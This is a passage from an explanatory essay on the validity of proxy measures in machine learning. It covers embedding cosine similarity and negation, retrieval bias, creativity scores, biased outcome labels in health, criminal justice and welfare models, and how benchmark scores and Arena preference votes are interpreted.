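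To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote 80 pairs of texts. The second text in each pair either kept or reversed the meaning of the first, in either similar or different wording. Nine embedding setups each scored pairs for two tasks, giving 18 comparisons between similarly worded reversals and differently worded restatements. Every setup did very poorly, and in 13 of the comparisons every reversal scored higher than every restatement.

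The results were better when Frias held the wording fixed. For pairs with high word overlap, the two best models scored a faithful version above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model in the agent system did no better than chance overall. The study had only ten pairs of each kind per task, but it suggests that some embeddings contain useful information about reversals, though differences in wording can hide it.

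*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something similar in models that match text to images. Adding "not" moved the text vectors in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of their length, but the similarity score did not properly reflect this shift.

Further training can make embedding models more sensitive to negation and stance. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved a model's handling of negation by training it on examples written by a language model, with little change in its general performance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) trained models to find arguments for a given side of a debate. This made them more sensitive to stance but could make them worse at recognising the topic. Training on a more balanced set of examples avoided this problem.

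*MOLDCAST* (2026) explains why training cannot make a high cosine mean "contradicts". If it did, a text that contradicts a sentence would have to be close to both the sentence and its paraphrase, because it contradicts both. The sentence and its paraphrase would then be close to each other, and the cosine would wrongly mark them as contradictory. For instance, if both have a cosine of 0.95 with the contradiction, their cosine with each other must be at least $2\times0.95^2-1=0.805$. *MOLDCAST* therefore uses the cosine to find texts on the same subject and a separate score to find disagreement.

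### Finding a passage that contains the answer

Many chatbots answer questions by first retrieving passages whose vectors are close to the question's. Their developers hope that a passage similar to the question will contain the answer.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 250 questions, each paired with two documents. One document was short and repeated the name in the question but didn't contain the answer. The other had a sentence with the answer, surrounded by unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the game's title and mentioned mixed reviews, while the second named Ubisoft in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town. The eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher only 0.4% to 8% of the time.

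These documents were built to combine several weaknesses, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary searches fail. In a fairer test, the documents differed only in whether their first sentence contained the answer. The results also depended heavily on the training pairs. The best models, trained on questions with labelled passages, clearly preferred the document with the answer, while Contriever, trained on unlabelled text, tended to prefer the one without it.

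Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight retrieval models, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding, favoured passages that named an answer the model already rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. For instance, if a question asks where someone was born and the model rates Paris as likely, it may prefer a passage that says the person died in Paris to one that says they were born in Lyon. Such a model is least useful when the true answer is unexpected, which is when the user most needs a source.

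### Distance as novelty or creativity

If a high cosine means "similar", one minus the cosine might measure novelty. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tests such scores on the plans and code of AI agents, comparing each attempt with earlier ones. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) argues for such measures because labeling by hand is slow and subjective, and because earlier research on creativity found that semantic distance could replace some of it. In one creativity test, people think of unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and answers further in meaning from "brick" score higher.

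An answer's embedding can be far from the prompt's because the answer is irrelevant rather than creative. A random word may be further from "brick" than any use for a brick. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) measured the distances between the main concepts in a text and found that they didn't reliably identify creative work. Rejected research ideas scored slightly higher on average than accepted ones (0.435 against 0.420), and conventional and unconventional solutions to problems both scored 0.402.

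Some of the evidence is positive. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) tested 55 language models. One test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different as possible and scores the average distance between them. The scores correlated with three measures of creative writing at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61, and still predicted all three after the researchers accounted for the models' general ability.

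However, the scores didn't predict whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.4, which scored highest, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A simple algorithm that picks distant words scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The test is useful for predicting which language models write creatively, but a higher score doesn't show that a program is more creative than a person.

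### The review of 17 papers

Li and colleagues reviewed how researchers support their measures of social concepts. They rated the evidence in each of 17 influential language processing papers from 2020 to 2025, on subjects such as hate speech, political ideology and emotion.

| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Check that the content is suitable | 6 | 11 | 0 |
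| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure of the concept | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Causal methods to isolate the concept | 0 | 14 | 3 |

A measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't track things it isn't supposed to measure, such as topic or length. None of the papers fully demonstrated this. Most showed that their measures were reliable, but a measure that only tracked topic could be just as reliable.

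The review is weak evidence about embedding similarity in particular, because many of the papers present labelled datasets or trained classifiers rather than using cosines to measure a concept. Li and colleagues also didn't have a second person rate the papers independently, and the line between "partial" and "yes" is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the lack of discriminant evidence is striking because topic and style are obvious alternative explanations.

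### Reducing the effect of nuisance factors

Li and colleagues suggest changing the text, the vectors or the score. The simplest change to the text is to keep only the relevant parts. To compare the missions of two organisations, for example, a researcher can have a language model extract the sentences about their goals and leave out the staff biographies. The researcher can also replace names with a neutral placeholder, so that two texts don't look similar just because they mention the same company. Replacing names makes sense only if they don't matter to the concept being measured.

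Researchers can also remove nuisance directions from the vectors. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, did this in four steps:

1. Label every text with the nuisance factor, such as its language or source.
2. Compute the embeddings and find the directions in which they vary with the label.
3. Remove those directions while changing the vectors as little as possible. Formally, choose the matrix $P$ that minimises $E\|PX-X\|^2$ subject to $\mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0$, where $X$ is the embedding and $C$ is the label.
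4. Compute similarities from the new vectors.

In a test on summaries of Swiss court cases in German and Italian, the model E5-large ranked the matching summary in the other language first 17.5% of the time before the change and 82.6% afterward. A smaller model, MiniLM, improved only from 0.3% to 2.3%, probably because it represented the content of text in these languages poorly to begin with.

The method needs labels for the nuisance factor and can remove useful information correlated with it. If most tweets in a collection are about immigration and most bills are about tax, removing the difference between tweets and bills also removes part of the difference between immigration and tax. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) adds that more complicated traces of a nuisance factor can remain, and that stronger removal may make the embeddings less useful.

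A third option is to subtract the score of a neutralised rewrite, which Li and colleagues propose but don't test. A language model rewrites the text to remove the concept and keep everything else. The researcher scores both versions and subtracts:

$$\hat{C}=f(e_{\text{original}})-f(e_{\text{neutral}}).$$

In the earlier example, where the concept had length 1 and the topic had length 10, suppose that a perfect rewrite reduces the concept part to zero. Its cosine with a reference text on the same topic is $100/(10\sqrt{101})=0.995$, and its cosine with a reference on an unrelated topic is 0. Subtracting these from the original scores gives:

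| | Same topic | Unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|
| Identical concepts | +0.005 | +0.010 |
| Opposite concepts | −0.015 | −0.010 |

The sign now shows whether the concepts match, whatever the topic. The size still depends on topic, because removing the concept also changes the vector's length. The dot product would give exactly +1 or −1 in both columns. The differences are also tiny. A rewrite that accidentally lowered the topic cosine from 1 to 0.98 would change the score by about 0.02, more than any number in the table.

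Rewriting a text to change one attribute often changes others by accident. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used rewrites to study reward models, which score the answers of language models. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a text, it often corrected typos as well. *RATE* therefore rewrote each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both versions had corrected typos.

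This works if the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects on the score simply add to the attribute's effect. Cosine similarity meets the second condition only approximately, because it divides by the vectors' lengths. *VoirDire* (2026) also warns that a rewrite can pass quality checks and still alter the target. Li and colleagues propose validity tests for the finished measure, which matter whichever remedy a researcher chooses.

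### When predicting well is enough

People who use embeddings may reply that a proxy doesn't need to measure a concept if it predicts the right result. This is reasonable when they only need a prediction, they have tested the proxy on similar cases, and mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A search tool can use cosine similarity to choose 50 passages for a person or a stronger model to read. Someone choosing a language model for fiction could use the Divergent Association Task to decide which models to try first.

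Good predictions on one set of texts may not carry over to another, though. Frias tried to repair the failed check by taking word overlap into account as well as the cosine. Frias fitted the new check to the 80 pairs from the earlier test, then tried it on two other sets of rewrites. It scored 75% on one set but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session. Guessing would score 50%. (These figures average its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites.)

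Accurate prediction also isn't enough when a researcher wants to explain a difference or compare groups. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that agrees with human labels because both tend to mark African American English as toxic. A study that used this score to compare groups of speakers could mistake a difference in dialect for a difference in toxicity.

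## Recorded outcomes used as training labels

Developers use records from hospitals, courts and welfare offices as training labels, such as diagnoses, arrests, medical bills and incorrect benefit claims. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what is recorded, which depends on who gets recorded as well as on what happened.

Suppose that 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have an illness. In group A, 80% of the ill people see a doctor, who diagnoses them. In group B, only 50% do. The recorded rates of illness are

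$$0.20\times0.80=16\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.20\times0.50=10\%.$$

An accurate model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps by their addresses, will learn this gap. If a clinic offers a check-up to everyone with a predicted risk above 12%, it will invite group A but not group B. Yet both groups are equally ill, and group B has more undiagnosed people (100 in every 1,000, compared with 40 in group A).

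Incomplete records distort the ranking when some ill people are more likely than others to be recorded. If instead half of the ill people in both groups saw a doctor, the model would predict 10% for everyone, which is too low but wouldn't favour either group.

### Health costs used for health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one. It predicted a patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme.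 Doctors decided whether to enrol the others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, as well as the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

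Care for Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also contribute. The study doesn't show how much each factor matters.

The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating a process that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation used patients' health in the year the algorithm was trying to predict.

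The researchers then trained three new models on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
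| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

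The number of chronic conditions is a recorded outcome too, since a doctor has to diagnose each one. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the study found.

### Strokes, arrests and fraud

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warned that models trained on badly measured health data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. *On the Hazards of Proxies II* explains the paper's example, a model trained on about 200,000 emergency visits to predict a stroke diagnosis within the week. The model's strongest predictors included earlier strokes, as expected, but also accidental injuries, colonoscopies and sinusitis.

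A stroke enters the record only if the patient seeks care, gets tested and is diagnosed. People who see a doctor about their sinuses may be more likely to complete these steps when they have a stroke. The list of predictors supports this explanation but can't show how much of the model's accuracy comes from predicting who uses care.

Recorded diagnoses also depend on who gets tested. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained on the doctors' initial diagnoses would therefore underestimate Black patients' risk of stroke.

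Courts use models that predict arrests to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Some researchers consider arrests for violent crimes a fairly unbiased label, partly because police have less discretion over them than over minor offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents reported by police in 16 US states. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the data included only people recorded as Black or White.

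Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by White offenders but 19% of those by Black offenders. The gap was also large for assaults, but small for rape and murder. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

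Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 10% chance of committing a simple assault that police learn about. Police make arrests in 26% of such assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, so the two people's chances of arrest are 2.6% and 5.4%. A model trained to predict arrest that uses location as an input would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. For drug and traffic offences, the racial bias may be in the opposite direction, because minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest for them.

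These arrest rates are probably too high, because the data leave out unreported crimes. Some police agencies may also fail to submit incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which could explain part of the difference between places.

Fraud records often include people who didn't commit fraud. A welfare office can see that a claim conflicts with other records, but not whether the claimant intended to deceive it. According to PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, a system in Michigan looked for such conflicts but didn't distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. DataEthics.eu describes a welfare model whose training data also mixed the two. Such a model may mostly flag people who struggle with forms or have irregular wages.

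Wrong claims could far outnumber fraudulent ones. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that consulting firms put fraud at nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors estimated 0.2% to 0.4%. If 5% of claims were wrong and 0.4% were fraudulent, a model could flag every wrong claim and no correct ones, and only 8% of the claims it flagged would be fraudulent.

A narrower label can help. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles) studied a model for unemployment claims that defined fraud as underreporting earnings. An agency can check reported earnings against wage records, although people can also underreport by mistake.

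### Five sources of error in a label

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, organise these problems with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. The diagram contains:

- $X$, the information available to the model
- $Z$, other relevant information, some of which the human decision-maker may have
- $D$, the decision
- $Y^*$, the target
- $Y$, the recorded label.

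Arrows run from $X$ and $Z$ to $D$, because people use what they know to make decisions. Arrows also run from $D$ to $Y^*$ and $Y$, because a treatment can change both a patient's health and the bill. Measurement links $Y^*$ to $Y$. $X$ and $Z$ are also connected to the outcomes, but the direction varies. For instance, smoking can cause a disease, and a disease can cause an abnormal test result.

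The diagram helps to identify five sources of error:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | $Y$ differs systematically from $Y^*$ | Managers' reviews understate some employees' performance |
| Intervention effects | $D$ changes the outcome | A student at risk of failing passes because of tutoring |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one decision | A court sees whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them |
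| Selection bias | $X$ or $Z$ influenced who received that decision | Judges rarely released one group, so the model has few examples from it |
| Confounding | $Z$ affects both $D$ and the outcome | Doctors treat patients who look very ill, and these patients die more often |

Only measurement error matters when the decision can't affect the outcome. For instance, estimating the calories in a meal doesn't change the meal. In medicine, lending and criminal justice, decisions usually affect outcomes, so several of these errors can occur together.

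### Selective labels

Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and hospitals see test results only for the patients they test. People usually make these decisions for a reason, so the missing outcomes do more harm than they would if they were missing at random.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical data in the records a model uses. A judge notices that 400 of them have relatives in court who have offered to help them, and releases only those 400. Of these, 40 (10%) reoffend. If the judge had released the other 600, 240 (40%) would have reoffended. The model is trained only on the released defendants, so it predicts a 10% risk for everyone. A court that released all 1,000 on this basis would expect 100 to reoffend, but 280 would.

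As with the chatbot's unrated conversations, no one can detect the mistake from the records, because they are consistent with any reoffending rate from 4% to 64% among the 1,000 people.

Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing information. If a strict judge and a lenient one hear similar cases, the lenient judge's records show what happens after release for some defendants whom the strict judge would detain, but not for those whom both would detain.

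In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used patients' later health to evaluate doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. They found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and didn't benefit, but left some high-risk patients untested.

### Outcomes changed by treatment

A successful treatment can make high-risk patients look safe. Suppose that, without treatment, 30% of patients with condition A would die, compared with 10% of those with condition B. Doctors treat 90% of the patients with A, which lowers their risk to 5%, and none of those with B. The recorded death rate for A is

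$$0.90\times5\%+0.10\times30\%=7.5\%,$$

while for B it is 10%. A model trained on these deaths would rank B as more dangerous. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat might then take treatment away from the patients who need it most.

A model can also cause this problem. If it correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the recorded outcome is survival, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A new version trained on such records may learn not to give the warning.

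Developers need to specify which decision a prediction assumes. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a school choosing students for tutoring needs to know who would fail without it, whereas a lender needs to know who would default if given a loan. Ordinary records mix outcomes that followed different decisions, so estimating either risk requires an experiment or additional causal assumptions.

### Labels chosen because they were available

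Some developers know that a label doesn't match their goal and use it anyway. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten articles about tools that use the text of health records to support clinical decisions. They found a mismatch in three:

- One tool was supposed to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official priority criteria. Its labels were past priorities, which didn't always follow the criteria.
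- Another was supposed to detect depression that doctors miss in cancer patients. Its labels were recorded diagnoses, so the patients whose depression doctors had missed counted as not depressed.
- A third was supposed to choose the best treatment for lower back pain. Its labels were the treatments to which patients had been referred, and the developers had no data on whether these worked.

The developers acknowledged these problems in their articles but continued because the data could still serve other goals, such as automating a process or testing whether doctors' notes improve predictions. The short descriptions of the tools were less clear. For example, the abstract about back pain referred to "optimal treatments", although the model had only learned to predict referrals.

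Kernahan and colleagues found the problem in three of ten tools, but that sample is too small to show how common it is. They also had to rely on what the articles disclosed, so some of the other seven may have had similar faults.

### Why high accuracy doesn't reveal the fault

Developers usually test a model on records that weren't used to train it, but those records contain the same errors as the training data. Improving the model's accuracy on the test records can make its decisions worse.

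In the example with two groups, suppose the model can't tell the groups apart at first. It predicts a 13% risk for everyone, which is too low but treats the groups equally. The developers then add people's addresses, and the predictions change to 16% for group A and 10% for group B. The average squared error against the records falls from 0.1131 to 0.1122, so the new model looks better. But it rates group A as higher risk than group B, although both are equally ill.

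Guerdan and colleagues separate the *measurement model*, the assumed link between the label and the target, from the *prediction model*, which predicts the label. Testing on unseen records checks only the prediction model. To examine the measurement model, they recommend a thought experiment called the *Oracle Test*, in which one imagines that a model predicts the label perfectly and considers what problems remain. For example, a model that predicted health costs perfectly would still give some Black patients the same score as healthier White patients.

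### Choosing a better label

The right label depends on the purpose of the decision. Total cost is a suitable label if a health system only wants to forecast its spending. But the care programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied mainly work by preventing health crises, and they increase some costs, such as primary care. This is a reason to use avoidable costs or a measure of health instead.

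When several labels seem reasonable, developers can train a model on each and test it on all of them. Guerdan and colleagues call this *outcome cross-validation*. The comparison of three health labels above is an example, and it shows why developers should also check whom each model selects. The model trained on total costs found a slightly larger share of avoidable costs than the one trained on chronic conditions (18.7% against 18.2%), but selected far fewer Black patients.

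Agreement between labels is weaker evidence when the labels share a source of error. For example, a new arrest and a new conviction both usually depend on police catching the offender, so a model that predicts both accurately may still be wrong about offending.

A better label often avoids the step that causes the error. If doctors fail to test some stroke patients, a researcher can look for later evidence of the stroke, as Philip and Ozkaya did. *On the Hazards of Proxies II* gives the example of knee arthritis, which radiologists grade on a scale developed in the 1950s on White British men. Black patients and those with lower incomes report more pain than others with the same grade, so a model meant to predict pain could use patients' own reports as its label instead of the grade.

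If no better label is available, developers can calculate how large the label's error would have to be to change their decision. In the example with recorded rates of 16% and 10%, the true rates are equal if ill people in group B are 62.5% as likely to enter the record as those in group A. If they are less likely than that, group B has the higher true rate. If developers have some direct measurements of the target, they can also test statistically whether the model predicts the wrong outcome.

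### Whether a flawed label can still improve decisions

Defenders of these models can reply that people make mistakes too, so a model with a flawed label may still be better than unaided judgement. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* supports this with a theoretical model in which an algorithm that learns from biased human decisions can reduce the bias if those decisions are also noisy enough. For example, an inconsistent manager sometimes hires applicants of a kind they usually reject, and the algorithm can learn from how those people perform. Eliminating the bias requires extreme conditions.

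Obermeyer and colleagues provide some evidence for the reply. They compared the patients who actually joined the care programme, 1.3% of the sample, with equally large groups chosen by their own models:

| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

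Selecting patients by predicted cost would have enrolled sicker people on average than the programme actually did, but slightly fewer of them would have been Black. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some patients were ineligible or may have declined to join. The doctors had also seen the original algorithm's recommendations, so actual enrolment didn't reflect their judgement alone.

A better test would randomly assign some decision-makers to use the model and others to work as before. Researchers would then compare outcomes that are closer to the target than the training label, including outcomes for people who were turned down. Liu and colleagues note that, without a model, many organisations use fixed priority rules, so those rules may be the right comparison. Even an accurate model can't improve decisions if nobody follows it, and they also describe a randomised trial in which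 caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations about programmes for jobseekers.

Before-and-after comparisons are less convincing. According to Liu and colleagues, pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessments, but the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of other reforms.

A trial should also include a version of the model trained on a better label, if one is available. If a model that predicts costs beats unaided judgement, that is a reason to use a model, but not to keep predicting costs when the same data could be used to predict illness.

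## Benchmark scores, preference votes and model-given grades

People usually judge a finished AI system by its accuracy on a benchmark, the votes of people who compared its answers with another system's, and the grades another model gives its answers. A system can do well on all three and still be unsuitable for a particular job.

### What a benchmark score counts

The literal question behind a benchmark score is: *What share of these questions did the system answer correctly, with this prompt, these settings and this scoring rule?*

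A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its settings and on the scoring rule. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 79.3% of the questions correctly when set to do little reasoning before answering, and 91.7% when set to do the most. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result on the benchmark's strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%.

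### Can it do this, and can it be relied on to do this?

These questions need different scores. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were correct, they calculated:

- the chance that a single try is correct, $c/6$
- the chance that at least one of four tries is correct, $1-\binom{6-c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$
- the chance that all four tries are correct, $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$.

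A model that gets five of its six answers right scores 83% on the first measure, 100% on the second and 33% on the third.

The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, which might differ only in names or layout. The strictest measure multiplies the third score across a group, which gives the chance that all 16 answers (four tries at each variant) are correct.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
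|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 100% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on all 16.

Models with the same single-try score can have different strict scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only $0.978^{16}=70\%$ of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. A model with the same single-try score that was occasionally wrong on every question would be far less dependable, since nobody could predict which questions to check.

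The right score depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs needs the model to succeed only once in 16 tries. A company that uses a model to read invoices, with nobody checking the results, needs it to be right every time.

These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If their errors were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time.

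*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised existing benchmarks and looked for the most difficult one on which a model scored 100%. The revisions were necessary because even a perfect model will score below 100% if some of the listed answers are wrong.

### How far a claim can go beyond the test

In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can support some claims and not others, and that claims further from the test need more evidence. They distinguish a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, from a *construct*, which people can't measure directly. Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table adapts their analysis.

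| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer other multiple-choice questions of this kind | The questions cover the three sciences well, and the result holds for new questions and settings |
| The model would pass a PhD qualifying exam | GPQA scores predict exam results |
| The model can diagnose patients | GPQA scores predict correct diagnoses, or there is a tested theory of how scientific and medical reasoning are related |
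| The model is good at reasoning in general | GPQA covers the main parts of reasoning, and its scores agree with other tests of reasoning but don't mainly reflect memorised facts |

Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper. Experts had written the questions and done better on them than non-experts, which supports the first claim. The paper didn't show that the scores predict performance on anything else, and it didn't separate reasoning from knowledge of the subject.

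As with the block test in hiring, GPQA scores that reliably predicted exam results would be useful for that purpose whatever ability they measured.

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so some developers test a model on a small part of it and estimate the full score. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) cites evidence that these estimates fail for the strongest models, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

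### Separating ability from measurement error

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. If a model's results on one mathematics test predict its results on another no better than they predict its results in history, the tests provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this idea to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The standard method, *factor analysis*, assumes that

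$$x=Lf+e,$$

where $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ is a shorter list of hidden abilities, $L$ states how much each task depends on each ability, and $e$ is error. For example, if a model has an ability of 0.8 and a task depends on it with a weight of 0.5, the ability contributes 0.4 to the score. The error covers whatever the shared abilities don't explain, such as confusing wording in one task.

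Larger models tend to do better at everything, so the biggest "ability" this method detects may just be size. In Kearns's data, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it was moderately correlated with model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores, with some error. Kearns also rescaled the scores because they level off near 0% and 100%. The result was three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly matched simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning (such as recognising sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps.

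Kearns concludes that the single general ability found in earlier research is mostly a stand-in for size. The evidence is mixed. A version that rescaled the scores but left out size produced nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have split up the dominant factor. The full model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method that ignores measurement error (1.156 against 1.473), but it did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.637$).

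The approach is still useful for showing that a benchmark's name is misleading. But the researcher first looks at which tasks a factor affects and then names it, so the approach can't confirm that the factor is the ability someone has in mind.

### Turning votes into ratings

Benchmarks need questions with known answers, and many requests, such as help with a letter, have none. Voting sites ask people to compare answers instead. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known of these sites, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

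The literal question is: *When visitors to this site compared two answers to their own prompts and chose to vote, which answer did they prefer?*

Sites usually combine the votes with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}.$$

The odds that A beats B are then $e^{\beta_A-\beta_B}$. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives predicted odds of 4.5 to 1 that A beats C, or an 82% chance, even if nobody has compared the two.

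By convention, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model. With an average rating of 1,000, A gets 1,151 points, B gets 960 and C gets 889. Small gaps mean very little on this scale, since a model that is 10 points ahead should win about 51% of votes.

Ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if every model became worse by the same amount. They also rest on the assumption that one number can describe each model's appeal. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three models differently: A, B, C in the first group, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same rating and predicts an even split of votes for every pair.

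Voters differ in their tastes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's preferences from about 115,000 votes on Arena and used them to simulate users choosing among ten models. The model that was best on average was not the best one for 53% of the simulated users.

A leaderboard also depends on which results companies allow it to show. According to Kearns, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Arena.

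### Length, formatting and the adjustment for style

Voters may prefer an answer because of how it looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f\gamma_f\Delta_f)}}.$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

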